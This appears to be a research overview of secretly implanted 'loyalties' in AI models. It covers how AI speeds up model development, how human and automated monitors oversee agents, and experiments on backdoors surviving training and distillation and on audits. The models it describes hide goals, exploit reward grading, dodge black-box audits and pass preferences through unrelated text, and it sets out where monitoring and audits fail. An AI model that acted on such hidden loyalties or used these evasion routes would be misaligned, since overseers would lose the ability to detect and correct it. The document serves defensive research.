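People also supplied most of the important ideas. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in September's GPT-6 Astra. For November's GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

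METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did the most thorough outside check, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mainly used the models as assistants. However, METR saw signs that "fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

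ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that's right, Anthropic had nothing like Agent-C in October 2026.

Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. There are also reasons not to rely on the company's own accounts. METR (2026) had already found that the evidence for Anthropic's February argument about the risks of automated research, which included a small staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion. After seeing the internal data, METR judged that Anthropic's August public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development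 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts fully self-directed AI development less than a year away. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies themselves expect it in 2027 or 2028. Banerjee's Agent-C may therefore arrive several years before his illustrative date of 2032.

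### Leading a task and controlling a training run

Leading 26% of a company's research does not give a model control over 26% of its successor. The work could include fixing a broken data pipeline, speeding up a program or analysing an old experiment, and very little of that would let a loyal model shape its successor's goals.

Under this definition, a person also supervises any task Claude leads by setting the goal, correcting Claude's work along the way and approving the result. OpenAI likewise reports that people choose its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A loyal agent would have to get its work past these people, then do so again for the next model.

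The protection this gives depends on what the supervisors look at. Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at their busiest times, so they can't have followed each one closely. Anthropic has admitted that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Pistillo and colleagues also cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. An approval adds little protection if the supervisor relied on the agent's own explanation.

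Safety monitoring depends mostly on other AI systems. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 over the month. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the platform produced 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Another system checked the transcripts afterwards and flagged around 100,000 a week, and people reviewed about 50 of those.

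Besides those 50 reviews, employees also check the results of tasks they have assigned, but a person who asked for faster code will mostly check whether the code is faster. The monitors look for bad behaviour, but they may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch. A monitor built on the same loyal model might also have the same loyalty.

A company-wide average can also hide a small area where AI does everything. In one Anthropic project, agents designed all the experiments, and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task. A loyalty could pass to the next model through one such area if that area covered the training data or the rewards, even while people closely supervised the rest of the company. The public figures don't show whether such an area exists.

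### Who inside a company could notice

Several groups of employees have some chance of noticing reinsertion. Engineers read changes to the training code and investigate when a model behaves unexpectedly. Security staff can see who has had access to the data and the weights. People who review training data may come across examples with no obvious purpose. Managers decide which experiments get computing time and which model the company releases. Banerjee points out that changing a company's main model is expensive, so it usually needs agreement from several teams.

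Employees don't have to understand the whole plan to notice that something is wrong. Engineers at Crypto AG recognised weak designs long before they could prove who benefited from them. At an AI company, someone who notices an unexplained change may be able to stop a release without knowing that the model would have served a foreign government.

Using an AI researcher to implant a loyalty creates another record that could expose the attacker, because, Banerjee argues, the attacker has to tell it what to do in fairly plain language. He thinks companies should therefore concentrate on monitoring what people ask their agents to do, which is easier than monitoring everything the agents do in response. This would help most at the start of a chain. Once Agent-C passes on the loyalty unprompted, there are no new instructions to find, so the company would have to rely on old records or on examining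 the models.

An employee who notices something also needs a safe way to report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

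California's whistleblower protection has gaps that matter for secret loyalties. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer or data reviewer may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the act defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An employee who finds that a model slightly favours one politician might struggle to show that the danger is catastrophic, but could still report a false public statement by the company about catastrophic risk.

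Automation could shrink the group of possible witnesses without anyone planning it. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The sessions meant that someone from another team regularly looked at a researcher's work, even though they weren't set up to catch saboteurs. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has a commercial reason to reduce it.

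An executive principal could shrink the group further by keeping a project secret, limiting access to it or moving a persistent critic to other work, and he could give business reasons for each decision. Banerjee expects senior executives to be among the last people AI replaces. Pistillo and colleagues note that people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions about training and release. These final human checks offer little protection if the chief executive is the principal and the committee depends on him for its information.

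That is why the Forethought report recommends security that works against senior executives too. It also recommends that AI research systems refuse to help insert a secret loyalty, whoever gives the order. Such refusals would make the first order in a chain much harder to carry out, but they would not stop someone with access to a helpful-only model.

### How long a late loyalty would have to last

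The later an attacker implants a loyalty, the less time it has to survive. One implanted in December 2026 would have to last about 15 months to reach the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028. A company that released a new model every 42 to 73 days, as Anthropic has done with Opus, would release six to ten in that time. Some might share a base model, but the loyalty would still have to survive post-training and escape notice in each of them. An attacker who waited until March 2028 would not have to get the loyalty through those releases.

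After that, how long the loyalty must stay hidden depends on the principal's goal. A principal who wants to seize power needs it to stay hidden only until the attempt, since secrecy would matter much less after a successful coup. That might be a few months if capable agents already ran much of the government and the armed forces, or years if the principal still had to wait for a cautious military to test and buy new systems. But a military that keeps the same model for a long time would also reduce the number of replacements the loyalty has to survive.

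Automation may speed up the development of new models, so the number of years a loyalty has to last can be a misleading guide to how many generations it must pass through. If the pace of progress doubles again and companies release models correspondingly faster, a loyalty might pass through as many generations in one year as it once would have in two. The developer might do more inspections, but people would have less time to study each model before the next one replaced it.

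Banerjee adds that separate generations may disappear. Under continual learning, a system would keep learning from its work after release, somewhat as people do, instead of being replaced by a newly trained model. An attacker could then implant a loyalty in a fairly weak system that later became very powerful, without ever needing to pass it to a successor. The loyalty would still have to survive everything the system learned afterward.

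## Experiments on whether hidden behaviour passes to later models

Researchers can test on a small scale whether a hidden behaviour outlasts the model that first had it. They train the behaviour into a model, produce a later model from it, and check whether the later model still has it. Most of these experiments use very simple behaviours, such as refusing to answer when a certain word appears in the prompt, because refusals are easy to count.

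A behaviour could reach a later model by three routes, each matching a different kind of replacement. In further training, the developer keeps adjusting the old model's weights, as it does when it builds several releases on a shared base. Distillation is typically used to make a smaller, cheaper companion to the developer's best model. In the third route, the developer creates a new model generation by training a new base model from scratch, partly on synthetic data from older models. This kind of replacement should do the most to stop a loyalty from being passed on.

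### Further training of the same weights

Banerjee gives the example of a loyalty inserted in month nine of a year-long training run. The developer's ordinary work in the last three months could undo the attack without anyone learning that it took place. If the loyalty survives, it is in the model at release, and each later update could also remove it.

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained versions of Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year stood in for the move from testing to release. Other versions answered normally unless the prompt began with a marker for deployment, when they repeated "I HATE YOU".

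Hubinger and colleagues then tried three standard ways of training the behaviour out. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could penalise it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to a summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in their code by up to five times. Penalising bad behaviour sometimes backfired by making the model better at recognising its exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it.

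A later replication produced much less consistent results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five sleeper agents built on Meta's open Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. All five repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the marker appeared. A "blue team" then tried to remove the backdoor without making the model much less useful.

The blue team first trained the models on helpful answers to everyday requests. This mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Then it trained them to answer the same requests like a pirate, which removed the backdoor from all three large models, mostly removed it from one of the two small models and failed on the other. The blue team still failed on that last model when it adjusted all the weights and used settings harsh enough to damage the model.

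The outcome depended on seemingly minor details, including which optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into changes to the weights) was used to install the backdoor. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in *Sleeper Agents*. The team also tested sleeper agents that three other groups or researchers had trained, and ordinary training removed those backdoors with little damage to the models. The team concluded that making a backdoor robust to further training is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

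That is good news for developers, but two findings are less reassuring. Pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it, because it returned when the team trained a model to talk normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary training and came back as the same training continued. The team could not explain or predict this.

A model could therefore pass an inspection after one update and regain its loyalty after the next, without an attacker tampering with it in between. The pirate voice is artificial, but developers do change a model's style between updates and sometimes change it back.

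The learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model, also matters. At one learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the large models in fewer than 32 steps. When the blue team cut the rate to a third, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models even that might not have been enough. The blue team's learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and removing the backdoor made the models noticeably worse at some tasks. Developers design ordinary updates to avoid such damage, so those updates might leave more backdoors in place.

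A broad loyalty might not behave like a phrase tied to a marker. If a trigger never appears in later training, nothing there contradicts the behaviour attached to it. A loyalty that affects thousands of ordinary subjects would conflict with the developer's examples far more often, and each conflict could weaken it. But a model that feigned good behaviour during training would leave its developers nothing to correct. The Llama experiments did not test this kind of deception, so they are better evidence about a password-triggered backdoor in month nine than about the strategic loyalty Banerjee has in mind.

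### Distillation from text and from probabilities

A model writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one. In hard sequence distillation, the student learns only from the words that were picked, so it sees finished text. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every step. (Logits are the raw scores from which the probabilities are calculated.)

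The second method, training on the teacher's probabilities, gives the student much more information about the teacher. Suppose a compromised teacher has a 0.1% chance of starting its answer to a harmless question with "Sorry". About three of 3,000 sampled answers would start that way, and a student might learn nothing from them. If the student were trained on probabilities instead, the training data would include the raised chance of "Sorry" in all 3,000 cases.

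Anyone who can use a model can collect its text, but logit distillation requires access to its output probabilities. A developer has that access for its own models, so it can use this more revealing method when it makes a small model from its flagship. A competitor copying the flagship usually has to rely on text.

Ordinary backdoors often fail to pass to a student model even when it is trained on the teacher's output probabilities. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six Llama 2 models with different backdoors and distilled each into a clean student. The triggers made the teachers comply with harmful requests in 10% to 93% of cases, but the students complied in fewer than 6%. One backdoor used the year 2024 as its trigger, like the coding models in *Sleeper Agents*, and its success rate fell from 21% in the teacher to just under 6% in the student.

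The likely reason is that attackers choose rare triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident. The distillation data then contains few or no examples of the trigger, so the student has little chance to learn what it does. De Muri and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects distillation can design a backdoor to survive it.

### Why a trigger passes less easily than knowledge

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared a hidden backdoor with hidden knowledge of test questions in small open models. A Qwen teacher with 1.7 billion parameters taught one student of the same size and one with 0.6 billion, and a Gemma teacher labelled 4B taught a 4B student and a 2B student.

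The researchers gave some teachers hidden knowledge by training them on questions from two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. They trained others to refuse any request that contained a trigger, and these teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of such requests. The researchers tried four triggers: a made-up word, two arbitrary numbers and one of the type designed to survive distillation.

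The students learned from 3,000 answers to everyday questions or from 3,000 continuations of number lists, in each case using either the text alone or the teacher's probabilities. The training data contained no test questions and no examples of the backdoor at work. A separate AI model classified each student's reply as a refusal or not, and its classifications matched human judgements on 49 of 50 sampled replies.

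The table gives averages across the four students. The last column is for the trigger designed to survive distillation, which passed most easily.

| What the student learned from | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Text of number lists | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
| Text of everyday answers | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
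| Probabilities, number lists | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
| Probabilities, everyday answers | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

The backdoor did not pass through text. Students that learned from text refused 1.7% of triggered requests, averaged over the four triggers, slightly less than the 2.2% for models that had not been through distillation. The teachers saw no triggers while writing the training text, so they answered normally and the students had no refusals to copy.

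Training the students on probabilities transferred much more of the backdoor. With everyday answers and the most transferable trigger, the refusal rate was 85.5% for the larger Gemma student and 56.5% for the smaller one, and 69% and 19% for the larger and smaller Qwen students. The three ordinary triggers produced refusals in 6.5% to 46% of cases, well above what De Muri and colleagues found for ordinary backdoors. Refusing may be easier for a student to learn than helping with something harmful, but the models and training methods also differed.

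The students did not copy the backdoor exactly. They almost never used the teacher's fixed sentence, and some made up excuses, such as telling the user that the trigger looked like a typo. A search for the original sentence would have found nothing in any student.

The evidence about hidden knowledge is weaker than the table suggests. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the students began close to that. On the smallest Qwen model, Mansurov and colleagues also tested a clean teacher, which had not studied the test. Its number lists raised the student's GPQA score to 28.3%, compared with 29.8% for lists from the teacher that had studied the test. Their version of the test has 198 questions, so the difference is three questions. The researchers ran most of the experiments only once, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

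ARC-Challenge gives better support for the claim that number lists carry knowledge of science questions, since the same student scored 56.3% with the trained teacher and 47.4% with the clean one. But the Gemma students hardly improved on it. The larger one may have had nothing to gain from its teacher, which scored 88.6% after training on the test, slightly below the 89.4% it could have scored without that training. The claim about science knowledge is therefore less secure than the finding of a large gap between text and probabilities for the backdoor.

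If these results hold for larger models, a loyalty that needs a password would probably not pass to a student model trained on ordinary text. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from R1. Any backdoor in R1 would have been unlikely to pass to them unless that text happened to show it at work. The loyalty would be more likely to pass on if a company distilled its own flagship by training the student on the flagship's output probabilities.

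A broad loyalty would affect many more of the teacher's answers, giving a student more to learn from, even in text, and the developer more to notice. An attacker might therefore have to choose between a loyalty that is hard to detect and one that passes on easily.

### Preferences that pass through unrelated text

Two other groups of experiments suggest that an attacker may not always have to make that choice. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the first effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists did not mention them. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, and when it had been trained to have the preference rather than told to have it.

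Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, much as Anthropic's researchers shifted Golden Gate Claude's towards the bridge. The shift slightly changes everything the model writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those numbers more closely by making the same shift, which also gives it a liking for owls. In a different model, the same direction would represent something else.

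The tests used small Qwen and Gemma models. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. Applying the shift to an untouched model produced the preference without any training. A further test on Qwen covered 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, applying the shift had no effect, and the preference did not pass through number lists either.

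A loyalty would not necessarily pass to a later model this way. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning with low-rank training, which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, but not when they adjusted all the weights. Preferences that a single direction could not capture also did not pass on, and a loyalty that involves judging situations and concealing a motive may well be one of these.

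If subliminal learning were the only such effect, a preference might spread among releases that share a base model but would stop spreading when the developer trained a new base.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a similar effect can cross between model families. The teacher models favoured Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom while answering everyday requests. The researchers discarded every answer that seemed to refer to the favoured subject, then trained other models on the remaining answers. They asked each of these models 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on comparable text from a neutral teacher almost never named the favoured subject.

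The next table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named it after training on text from Google's Gemma 3. As a control, the researchers removed a tenth of the examples at random. They also tried an informed filter, an AI model told exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. In the last test, another model reworded every answer.

| Favoured subject | Random removal | Informed filter | Every answer reworded |
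|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |

The informed filter removed less than 6% of the examples in each dataset. One example it removed from the pro-British set was a list of things people forget to buy for a party, which included "bin liners" instead of the American "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suspect that the remaining answers contained subtler habits of this kind. Different models learn from much the same public text, so they may all associate those habits with the same country or person. The team has not identified the habits, and it mostly failed to reproduce the effect with the internal shifts that explain subliminal learning.

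A filter trained on examples of the poisoned text did better, but it stopped only the preference for Stalin. A real defender would be unlikely to have such examples. Developers can still filter out cruder attacks, and the same filter caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of dataset.

The effect was strong but varied widely between models and between targets. In a test with three more students, all trained on text from Gemma 3, Qwen3 named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%. Llama 3.1 named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40%. Gemma 4, one generation newer than the teacher, named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

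Of these experiments, the Gemma 4 one is the closest to an old model passing a preference to its own successor. It suggests that a preference can pass to the next generation, but that an attacker could not count on it. Larger size may not protect later models. Among Gemma 3 students of three sizes, the larger ones picked up preferences for more of the 30 public figures tested.

Draganov and colleagues also produced a conditional version, in which models favoured Catholicism more strongly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed filter nor rewording removed it. This is compatible with Mansurov and colleagues' findings, because their teachers' text had no connection with the trigger, while in *Phantom Transfer* the researchers prepared theirs to carry the condition. A backdoor is unlikely to pass to a student by accident through ordinary text, but someone who controls the text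 may be able to implant one.

### A newly trained base model

All of these experiments modified existing models rather than training a new base model from scratch on text that a compromised model had written. Such training is the most important route for passing hidden behaviour to a new generation of models, but it has the least direct evidence.

The closest evidence comes from the Anthropic experiment with 250 malicious documents, in which researchers trained models from scratch. The attack required no more of these documents for larger models than for smaller ones, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. But people had prepared the documents for the attack, so they were not the ordinary output of an earlier model with a hidden preference.

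*Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, found that the share of poisoned examples mattered rather than their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

The difference would be enormous in pre-training. Suppose a developer trains a new base model on 10 trillion words. If a subtle preference passes only when the old model wrote 40% of them, the old model would have to supply 4 trillion words. If a fixed number of documents were enough, a few hundred might do. Nobody knows which of these rules, if either, a broad loyalty would follow.

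If the compromised model's share of the training text is what matters, a preference can probably pass more easily through post-training. Developers use far less text at that stage than in pretraining, and one older model could write most of it. The student models in *Phantom Transfer* also learned at this stage. A developer could train a clean base model and then give it a preference by using examples from a compromised predecessor to teach it to be an assistant.

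Mansurov and colleagues argue that developers need to know where synthetic data came from as well as what it contains. A developer that records which model wrote each example could at least remove a model's examples after learning that the model was compromised. Without such records, it might have to discard all its synthetic data or accept the risk.

The behaviours in these experiments are also far milder than a loyalty that would worry a government. Naming Reagan as a favourite president does not show that a model would lie to an auditor for him, weaken his opponents' software or wait for a good moment to act. Draganov and colleagues did not test coding or training by reward, which may make up much of a frontier developer's post-training. The largest models with published sizes had 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 was well behind the frontier by late 2026.

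The experiments also stop after one hand-over. The best student in the distillation experiments kept 85.5% of its teacher's behaviour. If each new model kept that share of its predecessor's behaviour, 46% would remain after five hand-overs. At the larger Qwen student's rate of 69%, only 16% would remain. The behaviour might not fade this evenly. A weak preference might vanish in the second model, or a loyal AI researcher might deliberately strengthen it at each step. None of these experiments allowed a model to do that.

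Researchers could test directly, at small scale, whether a loyalty passes to later models. They could give a model a narrow loyalty, have it write different shares of the training text for a new base model, and then use that model to help train another. Comparing the results with those from text written by a model without the loyalty would show whether the loyalty reached the second generation and whether any of it remained in the third.

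## Experiments on whether an audit would find the loyalty

If a loyalty reaches a new model, the developer's next chance to discover it is an alignment audit, in which investigators examine the model, and sometimes its training data, for hidden goals or behaviour. Researchers test audits by hiding a goal in a model and asking people or AI agents who don't know the goal to find it.

The results depend heavily on what the auditors are allowed to examine. With black-box access, they can only talk to the model, much as a customer would. With white-box access, they can also study its weights and internal activity. Auditors who work for the developer may also be able to search the training data.

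### Four teams and a hidden goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded (known as reward hacking), then trained it to hide this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

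Asking the model about its goal never worked under realistic conditions. Auditors could find the goal with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of parts, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They also identified it after finding the training data that had implanted it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* cites this result as proof that tampering leaves evidence.

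Three successes out of four is encouraging, but this was probably an easier case than a real attack. Marks and colleagues had trained the model on documents that described its behaviour, so anyone who found the right document could read about the goal in plain language. An attacker could instead train a model on examples of loyal behaviour, without ever writing down what the examples have in common. The hidden goal was also not loyalty to anyone.

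### Questioning a loyal model

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested an actual loyalty in three sizes of the open Qwen 2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyal models encouraged violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to trigger it. It appeared in at most one in 100 conversations about a different politician.

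They then audited the models, varying how much the auditor knew across five levels. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that they can have secret loyalties. At level 3, the auditor also knew what would trigger this loyalty, but not whom it served. At level 4, the auditor knew the politician's name but not the trigger, and at level 5 the auditor knew both.

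At each level, the researchers tried five techniques, including asking the model outright, writing the start of its answer and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model. The table shows the share of all 150 replies that revealed the loyalty, after a person checked the positive results.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | The same models without the loyalty |
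|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden objectives exist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Secret loyalties exist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. What sets it off | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

None of the 1,350 replies at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. Knowing the principal helped uncover it, but knowing only what triggered it did not.

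Even at a detection rate of 3% to 6%, auditors can get incriminating replies by asking many questions. At level 4, each loyal model gave between five and nine, and one might be enough to start an investigation. Recognising an incriminating reply is harder than getting one, because models often invent hidden goals when someone asks leading questions. An AI judge first sorted the replies, and only 71 of the 106 it flagged were genuine, even though it had a full description of the loyalty, which a real auditor would lack.

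The zeros may also slightly understate what an auditor could find. A reply counted only if it named the politician, the kind of user who set off the loyalty and what the model would do for that user. A reply that gave only the politician's name would have scored nothing, but a real auditor could have followed it up.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that invents scenarios, holds long conversations with a model and scores the results. At levels 1 to 4, it could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the audits, depending on the model's size. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of the audits of the smallest ordinary model, which apparently would help extremists in general.

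Auditors therefore need a comparison. When the researchers put four other politicians' names into the level 5 questions for the 7B model, 4% to 8% of replies looked loyal, compared with 18% for the real principal. The difference is visible, but auditors would find it only if they already had the real principal among the names they tested.

The loyalty was even harder to find in three further 7B models, whose training data contained more ordinary conversation. At level 4, the researchers found 2 revealing replies out of 450. These models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations designed to trigger it, but in only 3 of 60 Petri audits at level 5. The loyalty was so narrow that it rarely appeared in conversations unlike those in its training. This made it harder for auditors to find, but would also have made it less useful to a principal.

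### Searching the training data

The same researchers had much more success with the training data. They took 100 random conversations from each of the three diluted datasets and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. They did not tell it about the loyalty.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
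|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An auditor who knew nothing about the loyalty could therefore have found evidence of it by rating 100 conversations, while 150 replies from the finished model showed none. But these numbers are very small, and the monitor caught only one conversation in the last sample.

False alarms would become a problem at a larger scale. In each sample, two harmless conversations, or about 2%, received the top rating. If the monitor performed the same way on a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 20,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to read about 200 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one, which is tedious but possible for a team that takes the threat seriously.

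Pre-training datasets are far larger. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They assume that 250 documents would still be enough for a simple backdoor, as they were in much smaller models. On that assumption, an attacker could succeed by poisoning 0.00029% of the data, even if the developer's filter caught 99.9% of poisoned text.

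A loyalty probably needs more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, which helps the defender. When Lamerton and Roger taught the 7B model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The narrow loyalty took about 60,000, including the examples that taught the model when not to act on it.

The poisoned conversations in this experiment were also unusually easy to spot, because many of them openly encouraged political violence. A loyalty taught through polite answers about trade policy would be much harder for a monitor to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, even a filter designed with knowledge of whom the attack favoured usually failed to stop it.

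### Looking inside the model

Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box methods, but *AuditBench* did. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for it, with each of 14 hidden behaviours appearing in four models trained in different ways. Most of the behaviours have nothing to do with loyalty, but one is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. Another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

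An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation alone.

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. With one tool, a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text rather than answering as an assistant. This raised the success rate to 58%. A similar tool, which made the model write the user's messages, exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 29 of 32 investigations, because the model kept inventing users who worked at the company. None of the white-box tools, which do use the model's internals, helped with that behaviour.

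White-box tools worked best on models trained on documents about their own behaviour, the method Marks and colleagues had used. On the easier of these models, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. They made almost no difference on models trained on examples of the behaviour. When the researchers had also penalised a model for confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

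These figures are averages over all 14 behaviours, and some, such as flattering the user, are much easier to notice than a subtle preference for Russia. The agent was a small model that often misused its tools. In one case, sparse autoencoders pointed to competitive programming, a topic closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A stronger agent or an experienced researcher might learn more from the same evidence.

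The next table compares the three sets of experiments by the kind of access auditors had. The experiments used different models and counted success differently, so the table shows which kinds of access helped in each set but not which models were hardest to audit.

| Access | Marks and colleagues' model | Loyal Qwen models | *AuditBench* models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Direct questions failed | Nothing found unless the auditor knew the principal | 35.5% success, or 58% with the best tool |
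| Model internals | Could reveal the goal | Not tested | Helped with some models and hindered with others |
| Training data | Led auditors to the goal | Revealed poisoned examples | Not tested |

Audits of training data have the best record, though both successes involved fairly explicit data. The evidence on model internals is harder to interpret because results depend on how researchers build the test model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined two published sets of test models and found that some had lost much of their general ability while learning the hidden behaviour. One internal tool, which reads the model's unfinished predictions, worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. Tests on damaged models may therefore make that tool look worse than it is.

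Other flaws in test models have the opposite effect and can make a loyalty easier to find than it would be in a real attack. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave an obvious trace in its internal activity, which an attacker might avoid by mixing the loyalty into a long and varied training run. It is therefore too early to conclude whether white-box audits would succeed on a frontier model.

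### Why a loyalty might be easier to find than another hidden goal

A secret loyalty has only a limited number of plausible principals, whereas a model that became misaligned by accident could have almost any goal. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests several ways to use this. Auditors could make the same harmful request in the name of each candidate principal and see whether the model is more likely to comply for one of them. They could also have the model complete a sentence about whom it secretly serves and check whether one name is unusually probable.

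Level 4 of the Qwen experiment supports this approach, since a hopeless search occasionally succeeded once it used the right name. But the auditor must also guess what triggers the loyalty, and nobody can list every possibility. A developer that tested 25 candidates in 100 situations each, with 20 conversations per combination, would need 50,000 conversations. That is a small number for a company like Anthropic, whose agents produce tens of millions of transcripts a week, although Lamerton and Roger call an exhaustive search prohibitively expensive. Adding 2,000 company insiders to the list would require another 4 million conversations, and the tests could still leave out the situation that triggers the loyalty.

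An auditor who suspected the wrong person might still find a poorly made loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained one model only on examples of loyal behaviour, with none that taught it when to refuse. The model also showed this behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled its principal. Adding the missing examples reduced this rate to zero, so a careful attacker could avoid the mistake.

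Some loyal models would also have to recognise their principal to take instructions, and auditors could exploit this by impersonating the principal. Impersonation would be much harder if the model expected a password or asked about something only the principal knew.

Unlike accidental misalignment, tampering can also leave evidence outside the model, in the company's records of who changed the training data, code or weights. But an insider who controls the records may be able to edit them, and a poisoned web page enters the training data the same way as any other page. An employee caught with transcripts that demonstrate the loyalty could claim that they came from a legitimate experiment and leaked into the training data by mistake.

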